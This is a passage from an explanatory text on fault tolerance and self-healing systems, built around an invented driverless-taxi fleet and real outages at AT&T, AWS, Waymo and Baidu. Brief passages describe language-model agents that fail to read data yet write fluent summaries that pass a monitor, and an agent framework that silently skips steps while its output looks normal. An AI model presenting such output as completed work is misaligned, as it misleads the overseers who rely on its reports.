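ETSI requires the management software to test hardware that is not in use. It also points out that testing a network connection means sending data to something outside the machine, because a test that stays inside doesn't use the cable.

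None of these methods detects a wrong answer that arrives on time. For that, engineers use plausibility checks, which compare a value with what is physically possible, and cross-checks, which compare two sources for the same value. A taxi with a top speed of 15 metres per second cannot move more than 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that jumps by five metres in that time must be wrong. A cross-check might compare the taxi's speed from its wheel sensors with its speed from the satellite receiver. The tolerance of these checks matters as much as the timeout does for heartbeats, as Pony.ai found when a rounding error tripped its check. Waiting for several disagreements in a row reduces false alarms, but the taxi relies on a doubtful value in the meantime.

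In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues built two failure detectors for an experimental auction website. The simpler one looked for network errors, words such as "failed" in the web page, and impossible values such as a negative item number. The other also sent each request to a second, healthy copy of the site and compared the answers. Only this comparison could catch subtle errors, such as a changed bid amount. It worked because the experimenters had put the faults into only one copy. In normal operation, both copies would contain the same bugs.

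### Failures that only some observers see

Huang, Guo and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Gray Failure* (2017) that subtle faults cause most major breakdowns in cloud services. In a gray failure, applications suffer from a problem that the system's failure detectors may not notice. Their examples, quoted in the blog post *Gray failure* (2017), include severe slowness, random packet loss, unreliable disks and memory shortages. A server with a failing disk may answer every heartbeat promptly, since heartbeats don't use the disk.

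*SpraySense* (2026) explains that damaged packet buffers and faulty optical parts can cause data loss that doesn't appear in the network switches' own counters either. Its method relies on the way some data-centre networks spread packets over many paths, and looks for discrepancies in how that traffic behaves.

Redundancy protects less against gray failures than against clean ones. Suppose one of 20 servers silently fails every request it receives, and the system keeps sending it a twentieth of the traffic. A task that makes one call fails 5% of the time. A task that makes 50 calls, each to a server chosen at random, fails 92% of the time, because the chance that all 50 avoid the bad server is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the server had crashed, the detector would have removed it and every task would have succeeded.

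Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what different components detect as a failure. For the taxi fleet, that would mean checking whether the taxis' requests to the dispatch software succeed, as well as whether the dispatch servers report that they are healthy. The fault is probably in the taxi if one taxi has trouble with every server, but if every taxi has trouble with the same server, the fault is in that server, even if its heartbeats are normal.

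A fault can take a long time to diagnose even after someone notices it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a language-model agent system, cites earlier research on 101 reports of hardware that had slowed down without stopping. Some of those faults took hundreds of hours to diagnose.

Language-model agents can also fail in a way that gives the monitor a convincing false signal, which *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) calls "fail-plausible". For example, the shop's refund agent might fail to read the payment records but still write a fluent summary of them, and a monitor that looks for completed summaries would accept it. The paper's system has an observer that reads the agents' output once a day, as a human user would, and never alters anything. A daily check is reasonable for reports but too slow for refunds, because a day's mistaken payments could already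 have left the account. Each refund needs to be checked against the payment records before it is paid.

### Isolating the failed part

Isolation keeps a failure from spreading during the repair. In the taxi, the urgent task is to prevent split brain, in which both computers steer at once. Engineers prevent this with fencing. A simple version is a switch in the steering unit that accepts commands from only one computer at a time. Only the computer taking over can flip the switch. With fencing, a false alarm causes only one unnecessary handover.

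Setting limits on each program's share of a server reduces the damage a faulty program can do to the others. ETSI recommends giving each program a minimum and a maximum share of the processor, memory and network, and keeping the sum of the maximums at or below 100%. A faulty program that floods the network then cannot take capacity the other programs need. Some capacity sits idle, however, because no program can use what the others leave unused. ETSI concedes that the separation is imperfect, since the hypervisor cannot accurately measure how much of its own processing time it spends on each program's input and output.

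A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example settings for software agents. The breaker opens after five timeouts in a row, or when half the calls in 60 seconds fail, and it tests the service again every 30 seconds. If the refund agent waits ten seconds for each reply from the payment service, it loses 50 seconds before the breaker opens. After that, its calls fail immediately, and it can tell customers right away that refunds are unavailable.

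A circuit breaker that opens when 50% of calls fail within a minute won't open for a service that fails one call in five, although users would complain. In a minute with only two calls, a single error opens it, so the rule also needs a minimum number of calls. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it. When one agent finds that a service is failing, the others can then avoid it too, but one agent's mistake can also cut all of them off from a healthy service.

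### Repairs from cheapest to dearest

The simplest repair is to retry the failed operation. Retrying clears a transient fault, but it is safe only if repeating the operation does no harm. A taxi can safely request a map twice, but a refund request needs a unique number so that the payment service can detect a repeat and avoid paying twice. Retries also add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

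If retrying fails, the next step is to restart the smallest part that could be at fault. Programs in Erlang, a language Ericsson developed for telephone switches, consist of many small processes watched by supervisors. When a process crashes, its supervisor restarts it, and can also restart the other processes that depend on it. By default, a supervisor permits one restart in five seconds. If a second crash follows within that time, the supervisor shuts down everything beneath it and then itself, and the supervisor above handles the failure.

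Candea and colleagues measured how much such small restarts save. They divided their auction site into components that could restart separately, kept all important data in stores outside those components, and simulated 500 users. Restarting a single component took between 411 and 601 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 seconds for the whole application and 19.1 seconds for the server process that ran it. When they injected three faults, ten minutes apart, 11,752 requests failed with full process restarts and 233 with component restarts, a reduction of 98%.

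While a component was restarting, the site had users' browsers retry after two seconds. This further reduced the average number of failed requests per restart, from about 24 to 12 across four components. Delaying each restart by 200 milliseconds, so that requests already under way could finish, reduced the average to about two.

Component restarts cured 17 of the 26 kinds of fault tested, but in four of those cases the site went back to serving users with wrong data still in its database, which people had to correct by hand. Two other kinds of fault cleared by themselves. The remaining seven, such as memory corruption beneath the application, needed a larger restart, a manual repair or a separate mechanism in the data store. These proportions don't show how often restarts would work in practice, because the experimenters found no published study of real faults in such systems and chose the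 faults on advice from colleagues in industry.

Less disruptive repairs also make detection easier. A component restart caused 78 failed requests on average and a process restart caused 3,917. The detector could therefore be wrong 98% of the time, because 49 unnecessary component restarts followed by a useful one would still cause slightly fewer failed requests than one process restart. Even if detection took up to 53 seconds, a component restart would do less harm than a process restart that began instantly. This helps the taxi less, because a half-second gap in steering can be dangerous whether or not the alarm was real.

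A simple rule shows when to try the cheap repair first. If it takes time *c*, including the time to check whether it worked, and the dear repair takes time *D*, trying the cheap one first saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than

c / D.

Trying a half-second restart before a 19.1-second process restart saves time on average if the shorter one has more than about a 3% chance of working. If checking the result takes another five seconds, the chance has to be more than about 29%. If every smaller restart on the auction site failed in turn, the process restart would finish after about 28 seconds instead of 19, plus the time for all the checks.

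Restarting a program often works because it erases the program's memory. But a taxi's tracking program that restarts also loses its record of a cyclist who went behind a bus two seconds earlier. Designers can store the list of tracked objects outside the program, as the auction site did with its customers' sessions, or make the taxi slow down until the program has rebuilt the list.

The next option is to return to a saved state. ETSI describes network programs that keep a record of ongoing calls in separate storage, so that a standby copy can continue them. But the saved state may contain the error that caused the failure. Candea and colleagues therefore want the store to check its own contents and at least detect corruption. Going back to an earlier version of the software can also fail, because the old version may not be able to read data the new one has written.

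Replacement costs more because it needs a spare. In a software-based network, according to ETSI's *Report on the resilience of NFV-MANO critical capabilities* (2017), the management software can create the program again, add another copy to make up for lost capacity, or move the program to a different server. Replacing a taxi's computer requires a technician and a trip to the depot.

Rerouting completes the job by another path without repairing the failed part. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to software agents. When a tool fails, a program looks for another sequence of tools that reaches the same goal. If there is none, it explicitly prompts the language model to switch to a lesser goal. A comparison system built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agents, silently skipped a step in three of 19 scenarios and produced output that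 looked normal.

### Self-healing in mobile networks

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, specifies self-healing in TS 32.541. The specification covers restarting failed software, switching to spare circuit boards, and dealing with the loss of a whole cell (the area one base-station antenna serves). An alarm or a bad measurement triggers self-healing. The system then gathers more data, diagnoses the fault, saves the current configuration and carries out a repair. If the fault persists, the system tries again until it reaches a stop condition the operator has set.

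When a cell fails, its neighbours can increase their power or tilt their antennas to cover the gap. This remediation leaves less capacity for each user, because the neighbours have to share theirs among more users. Once the failed cell is working again, the network has to undo the changes, or the cells will interfere with each other.

The hardest failure to detect is a "sleeping cell", which serves nobody but raises no alarm. Without test calls, the operator can detect it only by noticing that calls have stopped, which takes much longer than noticing a missed heartbeat. If a cell normally handles 20 calls an hour at random times, the chance of a half-hour with no calls is e^(−10), or one in 22,000. An operator that checks 10,000 such cells every half-hour would still get about 22 false alarms a day. Waiting a full hour would practically eliminate them. At night, when the same cell may handle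 two calls an hour, the chance of an hour with no calls is 14%, so the operator has to wait much longer or place test calls.

### Robots that adapt to damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues showed that a robot can work around damage without diagnosing it. Before the experiment, they used a simulation of an intact six-legged robot to map about 13,000 gaits and predict the speed of each. They then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, adjusted its predictions for similar gaits and tried again. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes.

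Later research removed some of the limitations. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) developed a version that does not require anyone to return the robot to its starting point after each attempt. Their damaged robot relearned to walk while travelling between targets and avoiding obstacles. In *RMA*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation to infer changes in load or ground from the robot's recent movements. The controller adapted in a fraction of a second, without separate trials.

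Trial and error suits a robot that can stumble without serious harm, but a taxi with damaged steering cannot try ten ways of turning in traffic. The taxi could reasonably use such a method only within a limit that a simpler controller enforces, and at a speed from which it can always stop.

### AI agents that repair outages

Several research groups have built tests in which an AI agent must find and fix faults in a cloud service. AIOpsLab, from Microsoft and university researchers, contains 48 problems that range from noticing a fault to repairing it. The best agent in the 2025 paper solved 59% of them. IBM's ITBench, also from 2025, reported that agents resolved 13.8% of its scenarios for keeping services running. In OpenRCA, models had to find the causes of 335 real failures from recorded data, and the best model succeeded on 11%.

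The three scores are not comparable because the tasks and the standards for success differ. They are also a historical baseline, since the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. An operator considering such an agent should test a current model on faults in a copy of its own system.

The operator also needs to know more than the success rate. Suppose a service has 100 outages a year, and an agent fixes 90 of them in five minutes each. A person would have taken an hour for each, so the agent saves nearly 83 hours. If it makes the other ten worse, and each then takes a person nine hours longer to fix, the agent adds 90 hours, and the outages last longer in total than they would have without it. The test should therefore record what the agent did in the cases it failed to solve, and whether it acted when nothing was wrong.

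### How automatic repair goes wrong

One fault often sets off many alarms. If a taxi's power supply weakens, the cameras, the lidar and a computer may all report trouble within a second, and a system that handles each alarm separately will restart all these healthy devices. ETSI recommends grouping the alarms at each layer of the system, choosing the most likely common cause and passing only that cause to the layer above. Sending every alarm to one central program would be simpler, but the program might not keep up.

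A wrong diagnosis can also lead to repeated restarts. Huang and colleagues describe a storage server at Microsoft that had almost run out of space. Because of a bug, the software that distributed the work didn't detect this and kept sending the server new data, which made it crash. It restarted, received more data and crashed again. Eventually the restarts triggered a failure detector, which removed the server. That left less space on the other servers, some of which then failed in the same way.

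A limit on restarts stops such a loop, but nested limits multiply. Suppose an Erlang supervisor and the supervisor above it each allow ten restarts in a minute. If a process crashes immediately every time, the lower supervisor shuts down at the 11th crash and the upper one restarts it. The upper supervisor shuts down only after the lower one has done so 11 times, which takes 121 crashes. A third layer with the same limit would raise that to 1,331.

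Successful repair can hide a fault that is getting worse. Candea and colleagues made two components of their auction site leak memory, and had a program restart components whenever memory ran low. The site stayed up throughout the 30-minute test, and 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when full restarts were used. But the restarts did not fix the leak. If it grew twice as fast, they would come twice as often, and an operator monitoring only the site's availability would not notice until the restarts could no longer keep up. Operators should track the number of repairs as closely as outages.

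Candea and colleagues calculated that a group of 24 servers could have 683 component restarts a year and still answer 99.9999% of requests, but only 23 failures a year if each needed a process restart. They argued that software allowed to fail almost twice a day is easier to write. That argument holds for an auction site, where each failure affects a few dozen requests, but it is weak for a taxi, where the same bug may one day cause a failure on a bend. A restart also erases the memory contents an engineer would need to find the bug, so the system should save a copy first if there is time.

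The repair system can fail as well. ETSI's resiliency specification requires that a failure of the management software leave running services untouched. When the software restarts, it has to compare its stored records with the actual state of the network, which may have changed while it was down. A crash halfway through a multi-step repair is especially dangerous because it can leave a service partly moved. Each change to the software's own records should therefore either complete or have no effect.

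ETSI's *Report on availability and reliability under failure and overload conditions in NFV-MANO* (2021) examines these failures. A management program can repair its own parts, but it cannot detect or repair a failure of the whole program, so something outside has to watch it. The report calls this a monitor and says that a human administrator could be one. A second monitor could watch the first, but the chain has to end somewhere, and the last monitor should be as simple as possible, such as a hardware timer or a person who expects a message every morning.

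In the same report's scheme, a program that cannot repair itself sends an alarm. The monitor acknowledges the alarm and takes over responsibility. The program can then stop its own repair attempts, so that the two do not work against each other. When the monitor concludes that it has removed the cause, the program verifies this itself before clearing the alarm.

An alarm is a one-way message, so its sender cannot determine whether it arrived unless the system guarantees delivery. When a program receives an unexpected message, the monitor should check both the sender and the receiver before repairing either. In one of ETSI's examples, the receiving program treats the sender as faulty, but the receiver may be the faulty one, for instance if it has restarted and lost the record of its own request.

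### When to stop and call a person

ETSI considers automatic repair suitable for failures that are easy to recognise, such as a program crash or a memory shortage. It leaves people to handle several failures that occur at once or in quick succession. Kephart and Chess expected operators to trust automatic systems gradually, with the systems at first only collecting information, then suggesting actions, and later carrying out minor decisions themselves. An operator can follow the same order for each type of repair, and let the system act alone once its suggestions have proved right often enough.

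Every automatic repair needs a limit on how often it may run, how many units it may affect at once and how long it may take. For the taxi fleet, no repair should take more than 80 taxis out of service at once, which matches the 10% limit on the effect of any single fault. Repairs should also be reversible, so the system may restart a program but should not delete records to free up space.

The system should stop and call a person when any of these happens:

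- the same fault returns after a repair, or the time between repairs keeps shrinking;
- the last permitted repair has failed;
- the alarms do not fit a single cause;
- an independent check finds the service still broken after the repair program has reported success;
- the next step could destroy data or shut down the last working copy;
- more units need repair than chance would explain.

The fleet's 800 active computers should have one failure every five hours on average. If they fail independently, four or more failures in one hour should happen about once in two years. A fourth failure within an hour therefore points to a shared cause or a faulty detector, and in either case the system should stop restarting computers until someone has investigated.

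Calling a person takes time, so the system has to reach a safe state first. Candea and colleagues' repair program notified an administrator when its largest restart failed or when it detected a recurring pattern. A website can stay down while the administrator reads the message, but a driverless taxi has to park before requesting help. The request also needs its own timeout. For example, if nobody at the assistance desk acknowledges it within two minutes, it should go to a supervisor.

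Given these limits, the designers could add a row to the taxi's table of degraded modes. The table currently keeps a taxi out of service after the loss of one computer until a technician has replaced that computer, which is wasteful if a program has merely hung. Under the new row, a parked taxi may restart the program once and then the computer once, and return to service if both computers pass a self-test. If the same computer fails again within a week, the taxi goes to the depot, even if another restart would have fixed the problem.

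## Preventing many units from failing at once

Spare computers and automatic restarts protect a taxi from its own faults, but they do little against an event that stops the whole fleet. If 800 taxis failed independently, 100 of them would almost never stop on the same evening, but in Wuhan more than 100 stopped in one evening.

Many units can fail at once in three main ways. They may share a dependency, such as a mobile network, a map server or an identical line of code, and all stop when it fails. A fault may spread when one failing unit causes its neighbours to fail. Or a fallback that works for each unit alone may fail when every unit uses it at the same time. Large outages often combine all three. The beta-factor model describes the shared cause with a single number, but designers have to find the actual dependency or fallback to prevent a fleet-wide failure.

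### AT&T, 1990: a fault that spread

On January 15, 1990, about half of the calls on AT&T's American long-distance network failed over a period of nine hours. All 114 of the network's main switches ran the same software. AT&T had updated it about a month earlier to make recovery from faults quicker. The collapse went as follows:

1. A switch in New York detected a hardware problem, told its neighbours to stop sending it calls, and reset itself within about six seconds.
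2. It then began sending calls again. Its neighbours treated the first message as a sign that it had recovered, and started updating their records.
3. Sometimes another message from the same switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before a neighbour had finished updating. A misplaced instruction then made the neighbour overwrite data it needed.
4. The neighbour detected the damage and reset itself. Its backup processor ran the same program, so it gave no protection.
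5. When the neighbour recovered, it sent calls to its own neighbours and crashed some of them in the same way.

Each switch detected its error and recovered quickly, as its designers intended, but each recovery could crash more switches.

AT&T's engineers ended the collapse by reducing the number of messages on the network. A simple model shows why this works. Suppose a recovering switch has *n* neighbours and sends each of them λ messages a second at random times, and a neighbour crashes if a second message arrives within *w* seconds of the first. The average number of neighbours that each reset crashes is

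r = n(1 − e^(−λw)).

With 30 neighbours and 20 messages a second (both invented numbers), and a window of 0.01 seconds, *r* is 5.4 and the resets multiply. At two messages a second, *r* falls to 0.6 and the resets die out. A recovering unit should therefore build up to full traffic gradually, to keep the message rate λ low while its neighbours adjust.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Suppose the taxis send the fleet's dispatch servers 70 requests a second, and the servers can answer 100. A taxi that gets no answer within one second tries again, up to three times. Then a network fault cuts off the servers for half a minute. The taxis now send every request four times, which raises the load to 280 a second.

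When the network recovers, the servers work through the requests in order of arrival. By the time they answer one, the taxi has timed out and sent another. The servers are fully busy answering expired requests, and the load stays at 280 requests a second even though the original fault is gone. This flood of repeated requests is called a retry storm.

In 2021, Bronson and colleagues gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that a feedback loop sustains after the original trigger is gone. The dispatch system has two stable states at a demand of 70 requests a second, one healthy and one useless. To get out of the useless state, the operator has to bring the total load below 100 requests a second. Each request is attempted four times, so demand has to fall below 25, which means disconnecting nearly two thirds of the taxis.

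Several changes would prevent this:

- Capping retries at 10% of new requests would limit the load to 77 a second.
- Having the servers discard requests older than one second would let them spend their time on requests that taxis are still waiting for.
- Allowing retries at only one layer of the software would stop them from multiplying. If three layers each make four attempts, one request can become 64.

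The common remedy of waiting longer between retries helps with a short interruption. But if new requests keep arriving at 70 a second and each leads to four attempts, the load still averages 280 attempts a second.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were of this kind.

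AWS had another in October 2025, according to its published post-mortem. For resilience, AWS had deployed several copies of a program that manages network addresses. Late on October 19, Pacific time, two of those copies interfered with each other. A delayed copy overwrote the current address list for DynamoDB, a database service, with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region without an address, so nothing could make a new connection to it.

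Engineers restored the database's address at 2:25 a.m., but the outage had also disrupted a system that used the database to track the physical servers that run AWS customers' virtual machines. Its records of those servers had expired during the outage, and it now tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. The post-mortem calls this "congestive collapse". From 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of that system's machines, and it caught up by 5:28.

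New virtual machines then had to wait for their network settings. Some failed health checks while they waited, and automatic failover removed working capacity. Engineers switched off that failover at 9:36 a.m. Customers could start virtual machines normally again at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database's address came back.

### San Francisco, December 2025: an overloaded fallback

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may first ask a remote operator to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

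Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

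The city's records suggest that the trouble began earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car blocking traffic. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

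Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which the city relied on to get stalled cars moved, was also overloaded when many cars stalled. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

### The assistance desk as a closed queue

The invented taxi fleet has the same weakness. Its desk has 20 operators, and each request takes one operator a minute, so the desk can handle at most 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each of the 800 taxis needs help once per hour of driving, so operators are helping about 13 taxis at any moment. If requests arrive at random, roughly one in 20 has to wait for a free operator, and those that wait do so for about nine seconds on average.

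Now suppose that a blackout makes each taxi need help after ten minutes of driving, and that it cannot move until it gets an answer. The desk is always busy, and the 800 taxis take turns. The full cycle for one taxi is

800 / 20 = 40 minutes.

It drives for ten minutes of each cycle and stands still for the other 30, so about 600 taxis are standing still at any moment. In general, if *N* taxis share a desk that clears μ requests a minute, and each drives for *Z* minutes between requests, then

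stopped taxis = N − μZ

whenever the desk is overloaded. With a one-minute handling time, that happens when *N* is greater than μ(Z + 1).

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Taxis stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 1 minute | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 700 |

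The desk reaches its limit when the driving time falls to 39 minutes. It can therefore handle only about a 50% increase in the rate of requests, although it looks comfortably staffed on a normal day.

Engineers call this a closed queue because the number of taxis is fixed and a waiting taxi makes no new requests. The wait therefore levels off instead of growing without limit. The queue clears by itself when the signals come back on, unless stopped taxis have blocked the roads so badly that other taxis need help more often. In that case, *Z* falls as more taxis stop, and the overload can outlast the blackout.

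The operator could staff the desk for the blackout, which would take at least 73 people. It could reduce how often the taxis send requests. Or it could keep only 220 taxis on the road, the most that the desk can support at ten minutes between requests. Taking the other 580 off the road would barely reduce service, because only about 200 taxis are moving at any moment whether 220 or all 800 are on the road.

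Removing the taxis is slow if the operator waits until the queue has formed. Suppose every taxi has a 20-minute drive to the depot and needs help twice on the way. That adds 1,600 requests to the 600 already waiting, and the desk needs 110 minutes to clear all 2,200. If each taxi instead parks within two minutes' drive, they add only about 160 requests, and the desk finishes in 38 minutes. This may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended service.

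### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which raised the possibility that the cars had lost contact with their operators. Waymo has instead described a backlog. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, had considered both explanations. He also suggested, while labelling it speculation, that robotaxi companies may be poor at ranking, assigning and reassigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

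Published figures partly support him. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to a company letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, close to the 40 in the invented fleet. Even if all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, and every one led to a request, the agents would have received an average of 19 requests a minute. Seventy agents could answer 70 requests a minute if each request took one minute.

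The average load therefore doesn't explain the backlog, but a sudden peak or a badly managed queue could. This estimate is rough because Waymo has not published the number of requests, the agents also served other cities, and each agent may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. Waymo explains in its letter that it plans staffing from projected trips and mileage and from records of requests by city and time of day, but those records include few blackouts.

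In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge" and argues that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure".

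Koopman's description fits the evidence better. Waymo says the confirmation checks date from its early deployment and promises to adapt them to its current scale, effectively conceding that the fleet had outgrown them. There had also been a warning on June 8, 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. Both changes help in the queue model, because the first warns the operator early and the second increases *Z*. They would help less in an earthquake, when cars might need help with rubble or closed roads.

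According to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco traffic after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, apparently ran out of battery and blocked the road. This prolonged the jam that had drained their batteries, and the gridlock took hours to clear.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo already has four assistance centres and moves work between them if one fails. This protects against the loss of a centre, but a surge in requests needs more people. Waymo says in its letter that it can deploy additional agents, but not how many or how quickly.

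San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and new state rules followed in April. Under the rules listed in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies have 30 seconds to answer emergency services and two minutes to direct cars to leave an emergency zone. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can restrict fleet size.

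Outsiders still cannot check whether an assistance desk is large enough, because they don't know how often cars need help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### Wuhan, March 2026: a cause nobody has published

Baidu's Apollo Go taxis began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to a police notice quoted by TechNode (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. The police preliminarily attributed the stoppages to a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

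There are two unofficial explanations. A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which would mean the cars shared a dependency on the cloud. An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought it more likely that something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-check, in which case they may have shared a software flaw. Either way, stopping in traffic was an unsuitable response for 100 cars at once.

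Regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles across China and telling local governments to review their own safety arrangements, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Some cities began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

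Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but by early September neither it nor Baidu had explained the cause, according to FintecDaily. Other operators therefore cannot check their fleets for the same flaw the way telephone companies could after AT&T explained its network's collapse.

### Mapping what the fleet shares

Designers can look for such flaws by listing everything that more than one taxi needs and working out how many taxis would stop without each item. In the invented fleet, no single fault should stop more than 80 taxis, and a first map of these shared needs shows how far the fleet is from meeting that limit.

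| Shared dependency | Taxis it could stop | Way to reduce the number |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 800 | A second network with separate masts and power |
| Dispatch software | 800 | Ten separate copies, each serving 80 taxis |
| Driving software | 800 | Staged updates, with an older version kept in service |
| Security certificates | 800 | Different expiry dates for each group of 80 |
| Assistance desk | 600 in the blackout example | Fewer requests, and a cap on taxis in the affected area |
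| Street power | Every taxi in the district | Rules for dark signals that need no human confirmation |

The list has to include dependencies below the level of suppliers. Two mobile operators may rent space on the same mast. Ten identical copies of the dispatch software share the same bugs and may all rely on one database, as many services in Northern Virginia relied on DynamoDB.

Dividing the system into separate parts cannot limit the effects of a city-wide blackout to 80 taxis. For causes like this, designers have to make sure the taxis can keep driving or park without help.

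### Releasing updates in stages

A staged rollout sends an update to a few taxis first and expands only if they run without trouble. If a fault stops a taxi once in every *m* hours of driving on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *h* hours is

1 − e^(−h/m).

Eight taxis running round the clock accumulate 192 hours in a day. That gives an 85% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on average every 100 hours, but only a 2% chance of revealing one that occurs every 10,000 hours. Running the update on 80 taxis for a week raises the chance of revealing the rarer fault to 74%. If the whole fleet received the update, that fault would stop about two taxis a day.

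The calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random. Only a particular sequence of messages triggered AT&T's flaw, and the new software had run for about a month before one switch's reset set off the collapse. Pony.ai's rounding error was in its software for about three months before the crash. A trial lasting a few days would probably have missed both. Keeping the old version on half the fleet for longer would limit the damage from such a fault, but it would also mean maintaining two versions and delaying safety fixes for some taxis.

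Operators also need to roll out changes to data and settings in stages. In June 2025, a Google Cloud outage began when a policy record with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the program that read it. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but no earlier record had triggered the flaw.

Some messages, such as an order to leave an emergency zone within two minutes, cannot wait for a staged release. The taxi's software should ignore these messages if they are malformed and limit what they can make the taxi do. A mistaken order might then close a street to the taxis, but could not shut down their driving systems.

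### Losing contact, and getting it back

In the taxi's table of degraded modes, a taxi that loses its mobile link for two minutes parks in the next legal space. That is reasonable for one taxi, but if the whole network fails, 800 taxis will look for spaces at the same time, and those in a busy district may queue for the same few. The designers could give each taxi a stored list of parking places, in a different order for each taxi, and let it continue at low speed until it finds a free space.

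The taxis must be able to do this without the cloud or remote assistance. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. China's draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a driving system to handle an unstable connection or failed remote assistance by itself, according to the 凤凰网科技 column.

The taxis also need a rule for reconnecting. If all 800 reconnect within a second, the dispatch servers need at least eight seconds to answer them. The taxis wait only one second before retrying, so reconnecting could itself start a retry storm. If each taxi instead waits a random time of up to a minute before reconnecting, about 13 reconnect each second. Adding the normal 70 requests a second brings the total to about 83, which the servers can handle.

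## Testing vehicles, robots and services by injecting faults

The taxi's second computer, its parking rules and its random reconnection delay matter only when something breaks, so ordinary driving barely tests them. Engineers who wait for real faults may learn about the rare ones from accidents. Fault injection means deliberately causing faults under controlled conditions to see how the system responds. It can reveal design mistakes and supply the coverage figure, which heavily affects calculated downtime.

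### The procedure

Suppose the engineers want to know what happens when the planning program on the taxi's active computer hangs. The test has six steps:

1. State the expected behaviour, with limits. The second computer takes control within 0.5 seconds, and the taxi stays in its lane, slows to 8 metres per second and parks within ten minutes.
2. Choose the fault from a failure analysis or from field records.
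3. Choose where and when to inject it, here on a bend of 100-metre radius at 15 metres per second.
4. Run the same scenario several times without the fault. If the taxi sometimes leaves its lane anyway, the engineers cannot blame the hang.
5. Inject the fault and confirm that it took effect.
6. Record whether the system detected the fault, how long recovery took and what service remained.

The engineers should write down the expected behaviour before the test, because almost any outcome short of a crash can look acceptable afterwards.

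In *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), Arlat, Aguera and colleagues organised fault-injection tests around four sets and tried the method on a railway interlocking system and a distributed communication system.

| Set | Contents | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | What the engineers inject | A hang, a crash, a late plan, a wrong plan |
| Activations | The work the system does during the test | A bend, a junction, a pedestrian crossing |
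| Readouts | What the engineers observe in each run | Takeover time, distance from the lane centre |
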